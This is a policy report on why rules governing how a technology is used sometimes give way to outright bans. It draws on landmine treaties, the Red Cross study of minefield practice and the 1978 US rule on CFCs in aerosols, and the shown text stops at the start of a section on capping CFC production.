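# Why rules on how a technology may be used fail, and when bans replace them

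## Use rules, bans and what counts as failure

Governments can allow a dangerous technology under conditions or forbid it. International law does both for anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II, normally allows an army to lay mines that do not disable themselves after a time only if it marks and fences the minefield, has soldiers watch it, records where the mines are and clears them before leaving. The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, known as the Mine Ban Treaty, followed a year later and forbids its members to own any anti-personnel mines.

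A use rule, such as the 1996 protocol, allows a technology but limits who may use it, where, how or for what. A ban, such as the 1997 treaty, forbids making, selling, holding or using a technology, except for listed uses, called exemptions.

Several well-known bans replaced earlier rules on use. Some came after people broke the rules until governments lost patience, which is a common explanation for such bans. In other cases, people followed the rules but the harm continued, or the ban had little to do with how the rules were working. The difference matters to anyone drafting rules for a new technology, including frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

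### Where a use rule ends and a ban begins

Both landmine treaties combine bans with rules on use. Amended Protocol II bans undetectable anti-personnel mines and forbids governments to supply mines to anyone except states and their authorised agencies. The Mine Ban Treaty lets a state keep some mines for training in detection and clearance, but no more than the minimum "absolutely necessary". It also gives each state ten years, with possible extensions, to clear the minefields it already has. Until then, the state must mark, monitor and fence them, and the marking must at least meet the protocol's standard.

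Some exemptions are in the definitions, where a casual reader will miss them. Under the landmine treaty, a mine designed to be set off by a vehicle does not count as an anti-personnel mine, even if it carries a device that explodes when someone tampers with it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), which surveys attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity onwards, notes that the landmine and cluster-munition treaties look simple only because the complicated parts are in the definitions.

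Chemical laws also differ on where to draw the line between a restriction and a ban. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, uses "restriction" for both, defining it as "any condition for or prohibition of" manufacture, use or sale, in the text quoted by the Swiss government's *REACH Restriction* (2024). The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, uses two terms. According to *Chemicals in the Rotterdam Convention*, a guide from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a chemical is "banned" when a government has prohibited all its uses within a category, and "severely restricted" when it has prohibited virtually all of them. The categories are pesticides and industrial chemicals, so a chemical banned as a pesticide can still be used in industry. FAO says bans are fairly easy to recognise, but severe restrictions take judgement. A government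 that forbids all but two of a long list of uses may not have severely restricted the chemical if those two are the main ones.

One workable way to tell a use rule from a ban is to look at how it treats a use its drafters didn't foresee. A use rule allows that use as long as the user meets the conditions, while a ban forbids it until someone adds an exemption. By this test, a severely restricted chemical is under a ban with exemptions, and Amended Protocol II is a use rule even though it contains prohibitions.

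### The stages of control

A regulator chooses both how strict a rule is and at what point in a technology's life it applies. EPA's *Regulation of Chemicals under Section 6(a) of the Toxic Substances Control Act* describes a single power of the US Environmental Protection Agency that covers most of these points. The agency can prohibit or limit a chemical's manufacture and distribution, forbid one particular use, require warnings and record-keeping, regulate disposal, or make manufacturers buy the product back. Arms control agreements also apply at different points. Scharre and Lamberth distinguish those that keep states away from the underlying technology, those that prohibit developing, producing or stockpiling a weapon, those that cap numbers, and those that govern only its use in war.

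| Stage | What a rule can control | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Research, design and testing | Laboratories, designers and whoever funds them |
| Production and import | Whether to make the product, how much, and to what design | Manufacturers and importers |
| Sale or transfer | Who may buy, and with what warnings | Dealers, exporters and buyers |
| Possession | Who may hold the product, how much, and in what storage | Owners, from armies to households |
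| Use | Where, when, how and for what purpose | Every person who operates or applies the product, every time |

For most products, the number of people who must obey a rule grows from the top of the table to the bottom. A handful of firms may make something that reaches millions of downstream users, the people who receive it after it has left the maker or first buyer. A chokepoint is a stage with few enough actors for a regulator to watch them all.

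Rules for oil tankers show how much the stage at which a rule applies matters. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, compares two sets of rules with the same aim. Crews used to rinse empty cargo tanks with sea water and pump the oily mixture overboard, releasing about 400 tons of oil on an average tanker's voyage. One set of rules limits the discharge. Near coasts the water must show no visible trace of oil, farther out a captain may release at most 60 litres per mile, and the total for a voyage may not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. The other set requires tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water, or both, depending on the ship's age.

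Each captain has to comply with the discharge limits on every voyage, usually out of sight. Aircraft and naval patrols look for violations of the coastal and per-mile limits. The limit on the total is easier to check, because a tanker that arrives to load with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped its washings. The owner complies with the equipment rule once, and an inspector can confirm it in the shipyard or in any port. The two rules differ in distinguishability, or how easily an inspector can tell a permitted use from a forbidden one. An inspector can see whether a ship has a ballast tank, but a slick of 70 litres per mile looks much like one of 50.

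The rule that was easier to check was also more expensive. By Mitchell's figures, separate ballast tanks cost $5 million per ship plus $1,500 per voyage, whereas careful operation under the discharge limits could save $17,000 per voyage in recovered oil. Oil companies preferred the discharge limits. Both were use rules because they left tankers legal, so a regulator can evidently move to an earlier stage without banning anything.

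### Four ways a use rule can end

A rule has not necessarily failed just because people break it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes compliance, which is how closely conduct matches a rule, from effectiveness, which is how far the rule changes conduct in the desired way. Most drivers exceed speed limits, yet the limits seem to slow traffic. When Montana replaced its numerical daytime limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 percent to 5 percent in the first months. Compliance can also be high when a rule has no effect. After the Soviet economy collapsed, the Soviet Union's successor states complied perfectly with many pollution treaties without doing anything about pollution.

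A better test of failure is whether the harm that the rule addresses continues above the level its makers meant to accept. Applying this test still takes judgement, and a use rule can end even if it has not failed by this measure. It can end in four ways, and each leaves different evidence.

Non-compliance means that people break the conditions. Good evidence of it comes from sources other than the people under the rule, such as inspection results, prosecutions, chemical residues, aerial photographs, or sales too large for the permitted uses. The term does not assign blame. FAO points out that farmers in some developing countries cannot safely use certain pesticide formulations, although farmers in richer countries may be able to. If a label requires protective clothing that nobody in a district can buy, a farmer who sprays without it breaks the condition, but whoever thought the condition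 was realistic is mostly at fault.

A rule is insufficient when people comply with it and the harm continues. Under Amended Protocol II, an army that loses a minefield to an enemy attack no longer has to fence or guard it unless it regains the ground, and the force that captures the area must protect civilians only "to the maximum extent feasible". People could therefore walk into an unfenced minefield without anyone having violated the protocol. To show that a rule is insufficient, an investigator needs records of harm from places where independent checks confirm that users complied. Such records are much rarer than statistics on harm alone.

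Regulators often cannot tell whether people are breaking a rule or obeying one that is badly designed. For example, the International Whaling Commission set catch limits after the Second World War, but whale numbers still fell. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) presented this as a case of obedience to a bad rule, in which the parties "complied fully" with quotas that were too high. In 2000, Raustiala still described compliance as nearly perfect, but added a footnote on new evidence that the Soviet Union had falsified its data.

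Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014), in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, reconstructed the real catch from formerly secret Soviet industry reports and from interviews with whalers and biologists. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them to the commission. In the Antarctic, the fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported only 2,710. In the North Pacific, Soviet ships killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. Males therefore seemed overhunted, and the commission tried to relieve the pressure on them by lowering the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres. This encouraged whalers to kill even more females.

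Ivashchenko and Clapham also think that the legal quotas were too high, and that this was apparent within the commission's first decade. Cheating and excessive quotas both did damage, and the commission could not tell how much each had done. Many of its members knew that the Soviet Union was cheating, but probably not on what scale, and Moscow resisted an international observer scheme for years. Large-scale illegal catches stopped when the scheme began in 1972. The commission adopted its moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, years before the true catch figures came out. The usual sign that a regulator cannot separate cheating from inadequate rules is that its only data on conduct come from the people it regulates.

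Finally, a ban can replace a use rule for reasons unrelated to how well the rule worked. A substitute product or method may appear that does the same job at a tolerable cost, a campaign may succeed, or an industry may decide that a ban suits it. Timing is useful evidence of the reason, because a ban may follow new findings about harm and compliance, or it may follow a new product and a change in who was lobbying. Companies often withdraw a chemical once a problem with it becomes apparent, and FAO concedes that it may be difficult to know whether they did so for commercial reasons or out of concern for health. Bargaining can also produce stricter rules. In Mitchell's account, governments accepted the tanker equipment rule largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

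These explanations can overlap. A regulator may know for years that users are breaking the conditions but act only when a substitute makes it easy to do so.

### The problem of choosing cases by outcome

Bans of some kind replaced conditions on the use of landmines, asbestos, the ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs, highly toxic pesticides in Sri Lanka and the weedkiller dicamba, at least for a time. These cases are useful for studying how bans replace use rules, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because they were selected for having ended in bans.

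Researchers also cannot tell from the bans alone which features of a rule make a ban likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 use rules had conditions that inspectors could not easily check, and that 40 of those 800 ended in bans, as did 10 of the other 200. The ban rate is 5 percent in both groups, so hard-to-check conditions do not help predict bans. Someone who studied only the 50 bans would see that 40 of them followed hard-to-check rules, and could wrongly conclude that such conditions make a ban more likely.

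The sample is skewed further because failures are better remembered than successes. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas argues that history gives much more attention to failures of arms control than to technologies that states decided not to build. For instance, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The same is probably true of use rules, since a rule that people follow for forty years causes no scandal and needs no treaty conference.

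A sample of quiet, well-kept rules would make use rules look more effective than they are, just as a sample of bans makes them look less effective. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, warn against drawing policy lessons from the high rate at which states obey treaties, because states choose which treaties to write and often write undemanding ones.

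Two comparison cases are too few to show how often use rules fail, but they can disprove sweeping claims. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, was withdrawn and later returned to legal use under strict conditions, which is a counterexample to the claim that use rules always fail. The rules on how submarines may attack merchant ships broke down in wartime, but navies kept their submarines, so the collapse of a use rule does not always lead to a ban. Comparisons within a single case also help. Raustiala recommends looking for natural experiments, in which one thing changes while most others stay the same, as when one state alters a law and its neighbours do not.

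Cases as unlike as a minefield and a weedkiller become comparable only if each faces the same questions:

- What exactly were the conditions?
- Who had to keep them, and at which stage?
- What evidence is there on compliance, and who collected it?
- What replaced the rule, and with what exemptions?
- How has the replacement fared?

Bans can also fail, though this is easy to overlook because a ban can look final. Scharre and Lamberth treat success as a matter of degree and observe that even the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons have violators. A ban that people evade, or that governments later abandon, is evidence against bans, just as an unfenced minefield is evidence against fencing rules.

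## Anti-personnel landmines

Most weapons need someone to aim and fire them. A soldier who lays a landmine instead arms the fuse and leaves, and the victim later sets it off by stepping on it, catching a tripwire or disturbing it. Specialists call such weapons victim-activated. According to *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, an anti-personnel mine usually contains 10 to 250 grams of explosive and detonates under about 5 to 50 kilograms of pressure. Blast mines lie on or just below the surface and injure whoever steps on them. Fragmentation mines usually have a tripwire and throw metal fragments over a wide area, and some jump to about stomach height before they explode.

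A mine's fuse responds to weight or movement, so a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier, and it keeps working after the war ends. Mines from the Second World War were still injuring people in Libya and Europe fifty years later. Manufacturers have since switched to plastic cases, which last for decades in the ground and are hard to find with a metal detector. Mines can also move from where they were laid. Soldiers in southern Africa found that some had shifted 30 centimetres in the soil and that others were floating after heavy rain.

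A rule on how mines may be used is unusually demanding because it must be followed long after the mines are laid, whereas a rule about rifles applies only while a soldier is holding one. The soldier must choose the right place, and then somebody must keep the fence standing, the signs legible and the map accurate until the ground is clear, which may be decades later and under another government. Clearance is also expensive. By the study's figures, a mine that cost $3 to buy cost between $200 and $1,000 to remove.

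### The rules of 1980 and 1996

The first treaty rules written for landmines are in the 1980 Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. Governments adopted a stricter version, Amended Protocol II, on 3 May 1996.

| Subject | Protocol II (1980) | Amended Protocol II (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Wars covered | Wars between states, but not internal ones | Internal wars too |
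| Civilians | No attacks on civilians, no indiscriminate use, all feasible precautions | The same, in more detail |
| Records | Required for pre-planned minefields, encouraged for others | Required for all |
| Marking and fencing | Among the possible precautions for civilians | Marking, fencing and military guards, unless the mines disable themselves |
| Detectability | No requirement | A signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron |
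| Anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance | An accurate record of the location, or a neutralising mechanism in each mine | No more than 10 percent unexploded after 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 live after 120 days |
| Clearance | Parties try to agree on it after the war | Whoever laid the mines is responsible |

The two limits in the sixth row refer to separate mechanisms. Self-destruction means the mine blows itself up after a set time. Self-deactivation is the backup, which leaves the mine unable to fire once the battery that powers its fuse runs down. Hand-laid mines needed both mechanisms only if the army left them outside a fenced and guarded area. States that could not immediately meet the standards for detectability and self-destruction could take up to nine more years.

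The 1980 version applied to few of the people who were laying mines. By the end of 1995 only 57 states had joined it, compared with 186 for the Geneva Conventions, and it did not cover civil wars, where most mine use occurred. Much of the mine-laying of the early 1990s therefore did not violate it. The general laws of war did apply, and they forbid attacks on civilians. Professional armies also had their own manuals. Under a NATO standard, for instance, members' forces were to fence, mark, record and map every minefield.

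### The Red Cross study

In January 1994 the Red Cross invited military experts from various governments to discuss mines. They all agreed that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no known alternative, that their own forces used it responsibly, and that irregular fighters in civil wars had caused most of the harm. The following month the Red Cross publicly backed a total ban. It then commissioned a history of how armies had actually used anti-personnel mines, since nobody seemed to have written one.

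Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer who had been the UN's senior adviser on mine clearance, wrote the main text. Two members of the Red Cross's legal division helped edit it. Geoffrey Best, a military historian, searched major military libraries, and officials from a dozen countries contributed information. All the sources were open. The evidence for many of the recent wars is what Blagden saw on his visits.

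The survey covers 26 conflicts, from the North African campaign of 1942 to a month of fighting between Ecuador and Peru in 1995. Blagden found that forces had rarely used mines in line with international law or, where it existed, military doctrine. This was true of insurgents and of armies from both rich and poor countries. Blagden gives three reasons: some violations were deliberate, some were inadvertent, and detailed rules were impractical to follow in battle.

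Some forces laid mines to endanger civilians, and better instructions on fencing minefields would not have stopped them. The Khmer Rouge, a Cambodian insurgent movement, mined the land around villages and then leased it back to the villagers for most of the crop. In northern Somalia, Siad Barre's government mined wells and the tracks that nomads used.

In other cases the conditions lapsed unintentionally. During the Korean War, Australian soldiers walked into a minefield that Canadian troops had laid around an outpost without marking or recording it, and five became casualties. Where UN forces put up fences, Chinese shelling and heavy rain knocked them down. Zimbabwe inherited more than 1.5 million mines along its borders from the Rhodesian war, and people living nearby removed the fences and warning signs. Mines there had killed at least 66 people since 1980 and maimed an estimated 402.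 Villagers in poor countries used the posts and wire for housing or livestock pens, small metal signs to reinforce corners and large plastic ones as roof tiles, and in many places painted stones were the only markers not worth stealing.

Elsewhere, armies could not do what the rules required. The Rhodesian army laid a 359-kilometre minefield in 1975 and at first watched it and kept it within range of its guns. It gave up after a few months because the line was too long, and guerrillas dug through with shovels. Police reservists then scattered booby traps among the mines. Each squadron of army engineers developed its own methods, so engineers from one squadron eventually could not safely enter another's minefield. In 1988 South Africa's army dropped a plan for a 30-kilometre minefield in northern Namibia after its engineers objected. They said the work would take months and cost millions,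 that nobody could watch the whole line, and that an enemy could probably drive around it in half an hour.

The clearest counterexample is the series of wars between India and Pakistan. Both armies mapped their minefields carefully, shared the maps afterwards and soon removed the mines, and civilian casualties were reportedly negligible. The wars were short and fairly static, and most of the minefields were on farmland that both countries wanted back. Officers who met in Geneva in February 1996 to discuss Blagden's draft drew on this experience to list the conditions armies had needed to follow doctrine. Both sides had to be disciplined professionals fighting a short international war with a fairly static front, mines had to play a minor part, and the forces needed the time and resources to mark and maintain the minefields. The land also had to be valuable enough to clear, and the parties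 needed the money and political will to clear it promptly. Most wars do not meet all these conditions, so a rule that depends on them will usually fail.

The study warrants caution, partly because the Red Cross had already wanted a ban for two years when the study appeared. The experts at the first meeting unanimously defended anti-personnel mines and the officers at the second unanimously condemned them, so the verdict evidently depended on whom the Red Cross invited. The 26 conflicts are also not a random sample, since military historians seldom write about mines, and a well-kept minefield that hurt nobody would leave little published record.

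At least one government disputed the study's account of the facts. The study states that no army in Vietnam, including Australia's, kept full records of its minefields. Australia's defence minister, Ian McLachlan, replied that Australian forces had recorded and fenced theirs, sent the records to all the allied headquarters, and cleared the mines before withdrawing. The Red Cross printed his objection in the study. His objection covers only one army in one war, but it concerns the conduct that Blagden was trying to assess.

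The broad finding probably still holds. Some of the evidence comes from armies' own official histories, whose writers had no obvious reason to exaggerate how many soldiers died in friendly minefields. But the study doesn't show how often armies complied with the rules, and it is better evidence about military manuals than about the 1980 protocol. Eight of its 26 entries concern wars that ended before the protocol existed, and Blagden identifies only two entries, those on Croatia and Bosnia, as involving states that had joined it.

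Blagden also argued that armies would lose little by giving up anti-personnel mines. He found no war in which they had a major effect on the outcome. Iraq laid an estimated 9 million mines of all kinds to defend Kuwait in 1990 and 1991. American planners expected one division to need 18 hours to break through, but it took two hours. Other systems could also replace the mines for some purposes. On one border, South African forces connected sensors to fragmentation weapons on posts, and a soldier in an armoured control post decided whether to fire. They could switch the system off to let farmers and cattle through.

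### Self-destructing mines

The US government preferred to change the mine so that it would destroy itself within weeks and nobody would have to maintain a fence for decades. In a 1995 briefing that the ICRC study quotes, the US Army said that every anti-personnel mine it had bought since 1974 had a self-destruct fuse, and that the United States "does not currently contribute" to the humanitarian crisis. The Army also said that mines saved American soldiers' lives and made a smaller army more capable.

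Requiring mines to deactivate themselves follows the same approach as the equipment rule for oil tankers. A manufacturer complies once, in the factory, whereas fencing depends on soldiers and villagers for years. Proponents of battery-powered fuses suggested that 99.9 percent of mines could be made to deactivate, which matches the protocol's limit of one live mine in 1,000.

That would be a large improvement. One American aircraft could drop up to 600 mines in a single flight. Each container held 72 anti-tank and 22 anti-personnel mines, so about 140 of the 600 would be anti-personnel. The protocol would allow 14 of these to remain unexploded after 30 days. After 120 days, it would allow an average of one live anti-personnel mine for every seven such flights.

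Self-destructing mines performed worse in the field than their design figures suggested. A US clearance contractor in Kuwait reported about 1,700 that had failed to explode on time. The study does not give the number dropped, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from this figure, and some of the 1,700 may have been harmless because their batteries were dead. But clearance teams cannot assume that a mine is harmless. Humanitarian clearance aims to remove 99.6 percent of mines, and searching for a few live mines among many dead ones is as slow as searching an ordinary minefield.

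Blagden attributed the gap to manufacturers calculating failure rates from the reliability of the components. In war, crews drop mines from the wrong height, fly at the wrong speed or set the fuse incorrectly. Even mines that worked perfectly would be dangerous until their active period ended, and nobody can fence an area that an aircraft has just covered with them.

It was also unclear who would buy self-destructing mines, since armies around the world already held an estimated 100 million long-lived mines, which were cheaper. The countries that could make self-destructing mines wanted lenient rules for their own mines and strict limits on everyone else's. No government proposed a system for enforcing production standards, and many opposed checks on suspected illegal use.

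The study's experts went further and predicted that mines scattered from a distance would almost certainly lead to "vastly increased civilian casualties", though they had little data for this forecast about mass use. The American case was reasonable for an army that bought only such mines and laid them correctly, but it could work as a worldwide rule only if poorer armies made the same choice.

### From Geneva to Ottawa

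*An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) is an account by two Red Cross delegates to the final negotiations, one of whom, Herby, had helped to edit Blagden's study. It describes "widespread dismay" when the conference that adopted Amended Protocol II closed in May 1996. The conference had worked by consensus, so states that wanted to keep their mines could block stricter rules, even though more than 40 governments already supported a total ban.

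Canada invited those governments to Ottawa in October 1996. On the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria circulated a draft within weeks. Only states that had endorsed the aim of a comprehensive ban could vote at the final conference in Oslo in September 1997, and a two-thirds majority could settle any dispute. Governments that opposed a ban could attend as observers but could not block the treaty.

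These procedures mattered when states asked for exceptions. The United States wanted one for activities supporting a UN command that had concluded an armistice, which in practice meant Korea. It also wanted to keep anti-personnel mines that were packaged with anti-tank mines. Another state, which Maslen and Herby do not name, proposed letting countries use mines temporarily "under exceptional circumstances for its national security", as long as they obeyed the laws of war. Australia asked for an exemption for mines whose effects could be limited to combatants, although nobody seemed to have such a mine or to be developing one. The other delegations rejected all of these requests.

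The proposal to allow mines in exceptional circumstances would have weakened the treaty the most. Governments use mines when they think their security is threatened, so nearly every wartime user could have claimed the exception. The treaty would have regulated the use of mines instead of banning them, under looser conditions than the protocol's.

The treaty kept one distinction based on use. A Claymore, which throws fragments in one direction, is legal if a soldier fires it on seeing a target but banned if a tripwire sets it off. The treaty's verification rules are light. Members report annually on their stockpiles and minefields, and they can send fact-finding missions if they doubt another member's compliance. The Red Cross had urged governments not to let arguments over inspection delay the ban.

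Representatives of 121 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Amended Protocol II, which set stricter rules on use, did not enter into force until December 1998, a year after the signing and about three months before the ban took effect on 1 March 1999. These dates do not fit the common account that governments tried strict conditions, saw armies break them and then lost patience.

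Governments had seen older and weaker conditions fail, both in the 1980 protocol and in armies' own manuals. Blagden's study suggests that many armies would also have broken the new conditions, because they had neglected fencing, guarding and mapping before, but that was a prediction. The conditions that mines be detectable and self-destruct, which manufacturers rather than soldiers had to meet, had hardly been tried outside a few rich armies. The ban came when it did because its supporters had found a forum where no state had a veto, a campaign had pressured governments, and a growing number of officers doubted that the weapon was worth keeping. Maslen and Herby also credit the South African chairman at Oslo and the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales.

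Amended Protocol II has since applied to countries that stayed outside the ban, including the United States, Russia and India. These states most wanted to keep their mines, so their record can't show how the protocol would have worked for all countries.

### Anti-vehicle mines

The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines. They contain 2 to 9 kilograms of explosive and normally need 100 to 300 kilograms of pressure to detonate, so a person can usually walk over one safely. Amended Protocol II still governs their use, but its requirement for detectable metal applies only to anti-personnel mines.

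Like anti-personnel mines, anti-vehicle mines kill civilians who return home after a war. In Mozambique in 1993, a trailer carrying 18 people ran over an anti-vehicle mine and everybody died. Two years later, another mine destroyed a Land Rover in Angola with 19 people in and on it. Some irregular groups alter the fuse so that a person's weight will set it off. There is no sign that armies mark and record anti-vehicle mines any more carefully than anti-personnel mines, since they often lay both kinds in the same field.

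A poor record of compliance was therefore not enough to bring about a ban. Anti-personnel and anti-tank mines differed most in their military value. The ICRC study itself calls the case for keeping anti-tank mines "more understandable", because they are harder and more expensive to scatter in large numbers and their targets matter more to an army. It recommends stricter conditions for them: they should be detectable, armies should record them better, and they should neutralise themselves after a time.

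The Mine Ban Treaty allows anti-vehicle mines even when they have anti-handling devices, but a sensitive enough device lets a passer-by set off the mine. The treaty's definition of these devices covers only those that respond to tampering or other intentional disturbance. Several states at Oslo concluded that a mine which explodes at an innocent touch is a banned anti-personnel mine. Inspectors would need to know the fuse's sensitivity to apply this distinction, because a legal mine and a banned one could look alike.

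### The record of the ban

The treaty gave members four years to destroy their stockpiles, and together they have destroyed tens of millions of mines. They have also cleared a great deal of land. Croatia estimated in 1995 that it had 2.5 million mines on its territory, and in February 2026 its interior minister declared the country free of them. Worldwide, clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group.

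The number of victims seems to have fallen since the 1990s, but it is uncertain by how much. The US State Department estimated about 2,000 a month in 1994, or 24,000 a year. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025. The first figure is an estimate, and the second counts only known cases, so it is a minimum, as the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) points out. Several of the worst-mined countries of the 1990s have also been at peace for years, so the ban can explain only part of any fall.

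Casualties rose 10 percent in 2025, to the highest total since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) lists 1,955 people killed and 4,930 injured. For the remaining 44, presumably no one recorded whether they survived. Civilians made up 84 percent of the victims whose civilian or military status was known.

The total includes people killed or injured by unexploded shells, bombs and other remnants of war, though headlines often attribute all of these casualties to landmines. MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025) reports that, of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, improvised mines set off by the victim caused 2,077 and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540. The other 2,662, or 42 percent, came from other explosives, such as anti-vehicle mines and unexploded ordnance, or from devices that nobody identified.

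The treaty bans improvised mines that work as anti-personnel mines, but controls at factories and borders can do little to stop people from building them at home. A ban on production and transfer should reduce factory-made mines the most, yet annual casualties from those mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, reaching their highest level since 2011.

Much of the harm occurs in countries that have not joined the treaty. Two of them, Myanmar with 1,891 casualties in 2025 and Syria with 1,602, account for just over half the total. In Myanmar, both the army and its opponents are laying mines. In Syria, casualties rose by more than 50 percent, largely because civilians were returning to previously mined areas. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) lists five governments that the report's researchers found to be using anti-personnel mines: Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North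 Korea and Iran. Of these, only Ukraine is a member of the treaty. Armed groups were laying mines in another twelve countries.

Having only one violator among more than 160 members is weak evidence that the ban restrains states. As Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about treaties in general, states choose which ones to accept, and governments that expect to need mines are the least likely to join this one. A better test is whether members keep the ban when they feel threatened, and that record has worsened.

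Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced in 2025 that they would withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the security situation in their region, which borders Russia. Their withdrawals, the first in the treaty's history, have since taken effect. According to Norwegian People's Aid figures published in Teknisk Ukeblad, Poland plans to acquire nearly 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland intends to produce a million from 2028. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the treaty in 2025 and 2026, and it now has 162 members. Lebanon joined during an armed conflict, so not every government facing a threat rejects the ban.

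The five countries were free to leave because a member can withdraw on six months' notice. But if a member is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. Negotiators at Oslo included this delay because they expected governments to want to leave when the ban mattered most. Ukraine was already at war, so withdrawing would not have freed it until the war ended. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls this unlawful, since the treaty does not allow a member to suspend it.

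All five countries that left are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so they have gone from a ban back to a rule on use. Finland's defence ministry already argued in 1995 that anti-personnel mines were essential protection against invasion, and that its forces would mark and map them. Blagden replied that marking and mapping are notoriously difficult for an army retreating from tanks.

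## CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, are hardly toxic and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers found many uses for them. CFC-12 cooled refrigerators, CFC-11 made the bubbles in plastic foam, and CFC-113 cleaned metal and electronic parts. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were also propellants, the gases that push hairspray or deodorant out of an aerosol can.

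In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where intense ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then repeat the process, destroying thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's UV-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. A notice by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the Federal Register's *Sunshine Act Meetings* (1987) put the atmospheric lifetime of CFC-11 at 75 years and CFC-12 at 111.

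The harm CFCs do depends on the total amount released, wherever they escape and whatever the product was for. A kilogram of CFC-12 from a can of hairspray destroys as much ozone as a kilogram from a scrapped refrigerator. Landmines are different, because fencing a minefield makes it safer.

### The American aerosol rule of 1978

Aerosols were the obvious place to start because they accounted for over half of US CFC consumption in the mid-1970s, and other propellants and hand pumps already existed. In March 1978 EPA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) ordered an end to CFC propellants in all but "essential" products.

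EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) set out a timetable with three steps. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols by 15 October 1978. Firms that filled the cans had to stop by 15 December, and nobody could ship leftover stock between states after 15 April 1979. The exempt products included some inhalers, contraceptive foams, insecticides, and sprays for cleaning electrical equipment or maintaining aircraft. To be exempt, a product had to have no available alternative and provide an important benefit to society, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993).

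This rule, which the agencies called a ban, only restricted how CFCs could be used, and any use it did not mention stayed legal. It covered CFCs only when their sole function was to propel another ingredient out of a container. Companies could therefore keep using CFC-12 in plastic party string, where the gas also helped to form the string, and in noise horns, which contain nothing but the gas.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. The American Chemical Society objected that the rule would be the first regulation to rest on an "unverified scientific projection", and that a delay of a year or two would make very little difference to the ozone layer. In its half of the rule, preserved in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (2024), the FDA acknowledged the uncertainty but replied that the law did not require it to wait until people were injured.

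Companies evidently complied. CFC use in American aerosols fell by about 95 percent, which cut the country's total CFC consumption by nearly half, and exempt products probably account for much of the remaining 5 percent. Compliance was also easy, because only five companies made CFCs in bulk in the United States and consumers did not have to do anything. When the agencies proposed the rule in 1977, CPSC expected it to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans sold each year, and reported that products without CFCs were 8 to 19 cents cheaper. Many manufacturers switched early, and releases from aerosols had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, so the rule did not cause the whole decline.

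The gain did not last, because CFC use in refrigeration, foam and solvents kept growing. By 1985 the United States was using more CFCs than it had before 1974. If aerosols had made up exactly half of the original total, the other uses would have had to almost double to fill the gap. This is the clearest case in this report of conditions that companies followed but that were insufficient. The harm continued because the conditions covered only one use.

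EPA recognised the problem early and in October 1980 asked for comments on freezing CFC production and letting companies trade permits, but it did not follow through. Newer models suggested that rising carbon dioxide and methane would offset some of the ozone loss, and a recession had slowed the growth in CFC use. World production grew again from 1983, by about 5 percent a year.

### An aerosol ban or a cap on factories

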